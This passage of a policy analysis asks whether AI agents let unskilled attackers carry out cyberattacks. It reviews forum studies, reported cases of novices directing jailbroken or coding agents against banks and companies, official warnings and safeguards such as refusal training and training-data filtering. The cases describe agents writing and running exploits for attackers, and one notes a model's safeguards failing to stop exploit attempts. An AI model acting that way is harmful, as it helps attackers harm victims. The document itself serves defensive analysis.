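Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, studied fewer discussions but a wider range of forums, from beginners' sites to communities that vet their members. They analysed 163 conversations from 21 forums, comprising 2,264 messages posted by 1,661 people between 1 January and 31 July 2025. They conclude that criminals' use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity".

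They rated 40% of the conversations as low in technical expertise, 28% as medium and 32% as high. We can't infer from these ratings what share of the participants were beginners, because the ratings measure knowledge of AI, not of hacking, and apply to whole conversations in which experts and beginners may have mixed.

The participants disagreed about what AI does for beginners. One programmer wrote that AI had given them a false impression that they could write anything, when good malware still required advanced knowledge, but then wondered whether this view was just an attempt to protect their own job. Another, with some experience, found AI a huge time saver and was alarmed by what a beginner might do with it.

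AI tools made for criminals don't seem to have helped beginners much. The conversations mentioned 27 of them, but 21 came up only once or twice. Novices are badly placed to tell useful tools from the many that Dupont and colleagues judge to have been of little value or simply scams.

Both forum studies may also include posts by undercover security analysts, who have to join in to keep their access. Dupont and colleagues say they can't tell how many of the messages came from these analysts.

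### What agents could do when each study ended

| Evidence | Period covered | Agents by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Dupont and colleagues | January to July 2025 | Generally failed at long attacks without a toolkit built by experts |
| Hughes and colleagues | November 2022 to 10 December 2025 | Had carried out much of a real espionage campaign for a capable group |
| Guru and colleagues | March 2025 to March 2026 | Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could solve all of RAND's challenges |

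All three periods end before April 2026, when a model first completed one of AISI's long simulated attacks. The forum studies are mainly evidence about chatbots and early coding assistants. They fit the modest results of RAND's human trial. They don't contradict its later result with agents, because the models those agents used came out after the studies ended.

Anthropic's analysis includes a lot of agent use, since 80% of the people in it had misused Claude Code. But for most of the year, the models they used couldn't reliably complete a long attack.

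Differences in selection also help explain why the studies disagree. A keyword search of a forum finds people who tried AI, were disappointed and complained. Anthropic's sample mostly consists of people who kept going long enough to leave a detailed record. Most beginners who tried AI in 2025 could easily have gained little while a determined minority gained a lot.

### Three attackers who used agents

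Individual cases from 2026 give a better idea of what an unskilled person can do with an agent. *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case reconstructed by the security firm SOCRadar. A French speaker with almost no technical skill spent nine days directing an agent against more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls. The agent wrote the programs that looked for weaknesses, exploited them and copied the data. The person typed 1,801 instructions in plain, misspelled French, including a request for 13 files of a thousand customer records each.

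The attacker kept directing the agent, giving it about 200 orders a day, or one every three minutes for ten hours. The agent sent 5,779 requests to its model, only about three for each order. So the attacker contributed much persistence and almost no technical knowledge. RAND had suggested that AI helps novices partly by motivating them, and steady visible progress may have motivated this attacker.

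SOCRadar could reconstruct the campaign because the attacker had left a server open to the internet, with all the orders and 10 gigabytes of stolen data on it. An expert would probably have secured the server out of habit. The agent might well have been able to secure it too, but the attacker would have had to think to ask.

The attacker who breached 14 companies with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a similar weakness. According to *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026), the agents did the legwork, but the beginner left serious gaps in his own work. In both cases, agents made up for a lack of attacking skill but not for a lack of caution.

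Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reports a third, larger case, in which a security researcher watched a Chinese-speaking hacker break into the websites of more than 100 companies. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) puts the cost at about $5,000. This appears to be the NorForge case that Sanabria described, in which about 90% of attacks failed. If so, the agents must have tried about a thousand targets.

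The news reports establish the scale of that campaign, but a hacker who breaks into 100 websites isn't necessarily a novice. Sanabria is the source of the claim that the people behind the campaign had almost no technical ability.

### Who gets caught

Cases like these are good evidence that unskilled people can carry out real attacks with agents, but they don't reliably show how many do. Researchers learn most from attackers who leave their servers open, which beginners are more likely to do than experts. The published cases may therefore exaggerate the share of beginners among attackers who use agents. However, they also leave out beginners who were slightly more careful.

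The recorded cases also leave out failures. For every person who breached 14 companies, there may be many who paid for an agent, pointed it at a few websites and got nothing. Nobody writes reports about them, so we can't calculate a success rate from these cases.

It's also hard to judge skill from prompts. An experienced attacker may give an agent vague orders because detailed ones are no longer necessary, and spelling mistakes are very weak evidence. The open server is stronger evidence of inexperience, although experts occasionally leave one open too. Investigators would need to know what the person could do before they had an agent.

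### Warnings in autumn 2026

In July 2026 a developer released an open-source system that uses AI agents to automate security testing, intended for use with the target owner's permission. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints a 13 November alert in which the FBI says attackers had been using the system since at least August against industries ranging from finance to healthcare. In some cases they went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours.

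The developer withdrew the system on 8 October, but copies and a paid version remained available. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 installations visible on the internet at some point between June and late November. About 90% first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count doesn't measure how many attackers use the system, but it shows how quickly such a system can spread.

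The FBI made the clearest official statement about novices in its November alert, writing that the system lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. The user describes a goal in ordinary language and needs to do little else. The FBI is judging what the system makes possible, and the alert doesn't include how many of the system's users were novices. Skilled attackers have good reason to use it too.

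Most of this activity would also be missing from Anthropic's records. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' installations that investigators examined, partly because they were cheap. A later edition of the banned-accounts study could therefore show misuse falling even as total misuse grew.

*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that the head of Britain's NCSC expected a surge in incidents. At that point, experts hadn't seen exploitation rise in line with the number of vulnerabilities companies were finding. Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

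Both statements can be true. AI-assisted attacks can increase while the total number of attacks stays the same, if existing attackers start using AI for work they used to do by hand. Neither statement came with figures showing how much this was happening.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) details the second statement. The NCSC found that agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The agents were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, as some tests on cyber ranges had suggested. The NCSC warns that future versions may be quieter. The FBI adds that the agents move so fast that defenders have little time to act on an alert.

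The NCSC also said that the tools offer no new capability beyond what a typical attacker already has. This is compatible with a lower skill barrier, because the typical attacker in the NCSC's caseload isn't a novice. If an agent let a beginner do what a typical attacker can already do, the barrier would have fallen, but the NCSC would see nothing new in the attacks themselves.

The FBI published *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) on 5 December. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's official term for AI. The report describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement, and emphasises that the attacks are much faster than those by people alone. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the bureau didn't identify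 the groups responsible or announce any arrests. CISA, the US cyber defence agency, said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" such attacks. ThreatRoundup adds that people still choose the targets and supervise the agents.

### More attacks, faster attacks and new attackers

The autumn warnings combine three developments that can happen separately: more attacks, faster attacks and new attackers. Of these, only new attackers who previously lacked the skill would show that the skill barrier has fallen.

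Suppose 1,000 attackers each make 10 attempts a year and succeed 5% of the time, which gives 500 successful attacks. If agents allow each of them to make 30 attempts, there are 1,500 successful attacks with no new attackers. There are also 1,500 if 2,000 beginners join them instead, each making 10 attempts and succeeding equally often. A victim, or an agency that counts victims' reports, would see the same increase in both cases. The right response would differ, because arresting a few prolific groups would help a lot in the first case and very little in the second.

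Speed is also a poor sign of an attacker's skill. Either an expert or a beginner could be using an agent that gains privileged access in three hours. The speed may even help the expert more, by leaving time for other targets.

| Statement | More attacks | Faster attacks | New, low-skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 13 November | Campaigns since August, no total | Under three hours in some cases | Says novices can run complex attacks, gives no number |
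| NCSC, 24 November | "Marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, no total | Yes | Says the tools add nothing beyond a typical attacker's abilities |
| FBI, 5 December | Campaigns since October, no total | Yes | Describes the attacks' speed and automation, gives no number of novices |

The evidence for faster attacks is good, and the evidence for more AI-assisted attacks is fairly good. The evidence for new attackers consists of a few individual cases, the FBI's judgement about what novices can do, and Anthropic's report of less skilled people in live operations. Together these make it likely that some current attackers couldn't have carried out attacks before, but we can't tell from them whether such people account for 2% of the increase or half of it.

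A count of new attackers wouldn't show whether AI had lowered the skill barrier unless it also recorded how skilled they were beforehand. Hughes and colleagues warn that AI may push skilled programmers into crime by putting them out of work, which would add attackers without lowering the barrier.

Researchers could get better evidence from exposed servers by examining a random sample of attackers' installations instead of publishing the most striking cases. They could look for traces of each operator's earlier work, such as old code, forum posts or attacks from before 2026, and then compare the success rates of people who were already capable with those of people who seem to have started with an agent. Police could ask similar questions about the people they arrest, although arrests usually come many months after the attacks.

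## Why safeguards are harder to apply to a broad subject

Arrests come after the harm, but an AI company can act earlier by training its model to refuse certain requests or by keeping certain knowledge out of the model. Both methods require a description of what to exclude. For a narrow hazard, experts can write one that covers a limited set of organisms, techniques and papers. This restricts some legitimate researchers, but most users never notice.

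Any list of the knowledge needed for software exploitation would include much of computing. *RedSage* (2026) describes training a language model for security work on text that includes accounts of authorised break-ins, Linux manuals, short guides to everyday commands and standard defensive frameworks. An administrator needs the same manuals to keep a company's machines running. Harmful work can also consist of requests that each look ordinary.

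Even finding security text is difficult. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) used 795 keywords, including "authentication" and "encryption", to estimate how much of several training datasets was about security. A few keywords produced many false matches because they also have more general meanings.

Suppose a company receives a million requests a day about programming and computer systems, and 1,000 come from attackers. A filter that stops 90% of the attackers' requests and 2% of everyone else's would block 900 harmful requests and 19,980 legitimate ones, or about 22 legitimate requests for every harmful one. If the subject were so narrow that only 10,000 legitimate requests resembled the attackers', the same filter would block 200 of them. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a safeguard blocks more legitimate requests when more honest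 people ask similar questions.

### Refusals that spread

Biology has some of the same trouble. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, trained an open model with 14 billion parameters to refuse hazardous biology questions. The model then refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions. Its accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 79.2% to 1.9%, but its average score on harmless biology and general knowledge also fell, from 79.7% to 47.9%.

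Lee and colleagues did better by teaching the model the answers it was supposed to withhold. In training, they put a marker before each hazardous answer, and the model learned to refuse when the marker was absent. The company running the model controls the marker and never adds it for the public. Without the marker, the model refused only 33 of the virology questions and averaged 74.2% on the harmless material and 17.9% on hazardous questions.

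Lee and colleagues report that the method also beat the alternatives in a test on cybersecurity. But it is meant for models that a company runs on its own computers, so it doesn't protect a model that people can download.

### Filtering the training data in biology

Keeping knowledge out of a model's training data should be a more durable safeguard than teaching the model to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without hazardous biology. The researchers built a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents. About 92% of the main training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. The strictest filter removed the rest, while another version used a small classifier to decide which documents to keep in the last stage of training.

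The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the harder of two tests of hazardous knowledge, in which they couldn't compare the possible answers. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added afterwards.

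O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps isn't much for someone with the skill and computing power to run the first hundred. They think good training material would be harder to obtain. Their models were also small, and the tests covered knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to carry out an attack.

The filtered models could still answer questions when given a passage containing the information. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in that case, because a person with the same search tool could read the passage directly. This argument works well for a narrow subject, where one passage may answer the question. But in a broad subject, a novice doesn't know which passages to look for or how they fit together, so a model that can collate search results still provides much of the uplift.

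The paper also suggests that filtering should work for precise knowledge that "arises only from a small subset of training documents", which is close to the definition of a narrow subject. It suggests that filtering is unlikely to prevent general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Exploitation seems to fall between the two. Details of a particular flaw may appear in only a few documents, but the skill of working out why a program misbehaves comes from ordinary code.

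### Medicine as a counterexample

Even a subject as broad as medicine can be filtered out of a model's training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did this for models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology. On medical text, the largest model filtered with the best method did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

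That method removed individual words and word fragments. Removing whole documents instead reduced the equivalent computing only about thirtyfold. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for companies that train much larger ones.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for abilities that nobody wants a model to have, so they were willing to lose all of it. But a company that sells coding assistants can't give up programming. The drawbacks of filtering therefore seem to depend less on how much knowledge a subject contains than on how much of it the company wants to keep.

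Researchers also disagree about whether removing hazardous knowledge from a model makes its refusals worse. Lee and colleagues found that models refused more selectively when they could answer more of the hazardous questions correctly. Rathi and Radford found that models trained on filtered data learned to refuse medical questions better than models trained on unfiltered data. The two studies covered different fields and used different models and training methods, so it isn't clear which result would hold for security.

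### Would removing some of the pieces be enough?

The p^k illustration suggests that developers' filters should work better in a broad subject, where an attacker needs more pieces of knowledge and so is more likely to be missing one. If a filter removes a random 10% of all such pieces, the chance that all twenty pieces needed for an attack remain is 0.9^20, or about 12%. For a task that needs three pieces, the chance is 73%.

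However, a capable model can often make up for a missing piece by looking it up, working it out from general programming knowledge or taking another route. If it manages this 90% of the time, each piece is available with probability 0.99, and the chance of having all twenty rises to 82%. The value of a filter therefore depends on how much a model can reconstruct, and the best public evidence on this in cybersecurity comes from a Chinese company.

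### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company reduced the model's offensive abilities before releasing the weights. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot had noticed that the model became steadily better at exploitation as training continued. It traced this to security material in the general training text and to security tasks among the exercises used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. To weaken these abilities, the company removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

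Moonshot then compared versions trained with and without the removed material. In its in-house test, an agent receives a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has three attempts to produce a working exploit. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results for these and two other models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
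|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, security material removed | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

With the security material, the new model gained 57 percentage points over K3. Removing that material reduced the gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. General coding skill is the obvious candidate to explain the rest. Writing exploits requires reading unfamiliar code, testing ideas and recovering from errors, which are all part of ordinary programming.

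A score near 100% leaves little room for differences, so the cuts may have mattered more than the 9.5-point drop suggests. The share of unsolved tasks doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. The odds of success fell from about 9.5 to 1 to about 4.3 to 1, compared with 1 to 2 for K3. On a logarithmic scale of odds, which allows for the ceiling, the cuts removed about 27% of the gain, still much less than half.

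There are several reasons why this doesn't prove that general coding skill carries most of the ability:

- K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, as the announcement on Kimi's website explains, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start.
- Ordinary code contains many security lessons, such as corrections of dangerous mistakes, and the filter may have missed them.
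- The hint and source code supply some of the knowledge that an attacker would normally have to find, so the test may understate what the model lost.
- On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, the score rose only from 55.95% for K3 to 61.2% for K3.1 Pro. That seems a small improvement in coding to explain such a large one in exploitation, although the two scales aren't comparable.

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that, in British and American government tests, K3 failed to take control in any of 41 tasks on the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects such results to an American official's allegation that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. If K3 copied that model's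 general abilities without its exploitation skills, it would be an unusually low starting point, and some of K3.1 Pro's gain would just be catching up.

A cleaner but very expensive experiment would train two large coding models from scratch, one with security text and one without, and compare them on ordinary programming and exploitation. Until someone runs it, the Kimi result is good evidence that removing security material late in training isn't enough, but weaker evidence about removing it from the beginning.

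### Staying behind the frontier

Kimi scored lower than DeepSeek's open model on this test, but would have beaten it if the security material had not been cut. Moonshot aimed to avoid extending what freely available models can do, and it also says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is a reasonable way to judge the marginal risk of a single release.

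Comparing an open model with closed ones is a much weaker limit on all releases together than on a single release, because when closed models improve, an open model can improve too and still remain behind them. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses a similar comparison. Meta released a coding model with 32 billion parameters partly because it was no better at hacking than other open models. The model solved 10 of 40 capture-the-flag challenges and didn't fully break into any of ten practice machines, so the decision seems easy to defend. But if every developer compares its model with the others, open models can become steadily more dangerous without any one release adding much risk.

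### Blocking what is clearly prohibited

A company can block narrow parts of a broad subject instead of the whole subject. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that detect and block prohibited activity as it happens, such as developing ransomware or stealing data on a large scale. These activities have few legitimate uses, so blocking them does little to hinder defenders.

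Much of an attack lies outside those parts. Techniques such as hiding code from security tools were about as common among Anthropic's lowest-risk banned users as among its highest-risk ones. Anthropic is therefore developing ways to detect patterns across many steps, such as an agent carrying out a whole operation by itself. This should work better than judging requests one at a time, but it requires the company to see the whole operation. Refusals can still slow people down, as they did in RAND's trial.

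### Verifying defenders

For the large area in between, companies can base access on who the user is. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets defenders continue to use its models for higher-risk dual-use work. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber similarly gives users who verify their identity more freedom to do security work. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a comparable approach for biology, in which a filtered model could consult a database of sensitive knowledge only when working with trusted users. This is easier to arrange for subjects whose sensitive knowledge fits in a database.

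Verification makes access harder for honest people. A security team that discovers an intrusion at night can't wait days for approval. Large companies can easily show that they employ defenders, but students, volunteers who maintain free software and people at small firms may find it harder to show that their work is defensive. Some of them look after little-used programs that experts have mostly ignored, where AI could help defenders most.

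These schemes probably hinder novices more than experts, because a novice has no professional record to show. That is useful if the main worry is unskilled attackers. But a beginner who wants to learn defence looks much like one who wants to attack, and a strict scheme will turn both away.

Moonshot argues the opposite, that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, is more doubtful, because a defender has to guard every way in while an attacker needs only one success, and because defenders may hesitate to use unreliable AI tools on important systems. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts tended to think that AI would favour attackers, at least in the short term. How much defenders benefit probably varies between organisations, since a company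 that can quickly fix the flaws a model finds gains far more than one that can't.

### Restricting models and patching faster

Companies can also withhold their strongest models from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This limits access only until an open model catches up, which AISI estimated in July 2026 would take 4 to 7 months.

Open models also have weaker safeguards. TechInformed reports that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack systems during the government tests. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". K3 trailed the best closed models, but in Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it still solved several challenges, including some that involved breaking into more than one machine.

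Faster patching works whichever AI model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none. It also determines how much restricting access to a model helps. If defenders get a model six months early and use it to find and fix flaws, many attacks will fail when everyone else gets a similar model. If they find the flaws but don't install the patches, the delay may even help attackers, because each patch reveals a flaw that remains on unpatched machines. Verizon's figures on slow patching suggest that many organisations aren't ready to use the extra time well.

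### Thresholds for cyber and biological risk

Companies use frontier safety frameworks to decide when to apply these measures. Zhang describes the frameworks as if-then commitments, in which a company adds specified safeguards if a model's abilities cross a stated threshold. These safeguards include limiting access to verified users or, at a higher threshold, not releasing the model to the public. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act.

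The following table compares the cyber sections of four such documents, using wording from the EU Code of July 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 and the thresholds in Meta's report of May 2026. Companies revise these documents fairly often.

| Document | Novice uplift | Expert uplift | Autonomous attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
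| EU Code | Covers lower "barriers to entry" | Covers greater impact from attacks, without naming experts | Gives automated discovery of flaws as an example |
| OpenAI | Not named, but covers "bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Not named | Covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" |
| Google DeepMind | Covers "uplift" in high-impact attacks, whatever the attacker's skill | Same threshold | Not named in the threshold |
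| Meta | Not named | Not named | Covers automated attacks on well-protected company networks |

The companies are much more explicit about attackers' skill in their biology thresholds than in their cybersecurity ones. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology concerns help for "novice" actors, and its "Critical" threshold includes helping an expert create a new kind of threat. Google DeepMind refers to attackers with low to medium resources. Meta has one threshold for helping people of low or moderate skill with medium-impact weapons and another for helping highly skilled people with high-impact ones. Only the EU Code refers to lower barriers to entry in both fields.

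The difference makes some sense. In biology, companies fear that one more capable person could cause a catastrophe, so it matters who becomes capable. In cybersecurity, unskilled attackers with ready-made tools are already common, and automation can let a few attackers reach many victims. But novices with agents may cause most of their harm through small attacks on badly protected organisations, and the thresholds are poorly suited to those attacks. The EU Code's category concerns large-scale, sophisticated attacks. Meta's thresholds require success against well-protected systems or the discovery of critical unknown flaws in popular software. OpenAI's threshold is broader because it also covers automated discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

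Meta's tests of its coding model measured what the model could do, and no novices took part. Meta also assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models, so it didn't test what the model could do after someone retrained it. That assumption fits a novice working alone, but novices have long relied on tools that more skilled people prepared.

Zhang proposes that before running a test, developers describe the attacker by six attributes, including technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, money and time. For software exploitation, they should describe the target just as carefully. A test could measure how often a person with no security training, given an agent and $100, can break into a simulated small company that is months behind on its patches. A model could fail against a hardened network, stay below Meta's thresholds and still succeed in most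 of those attempts.
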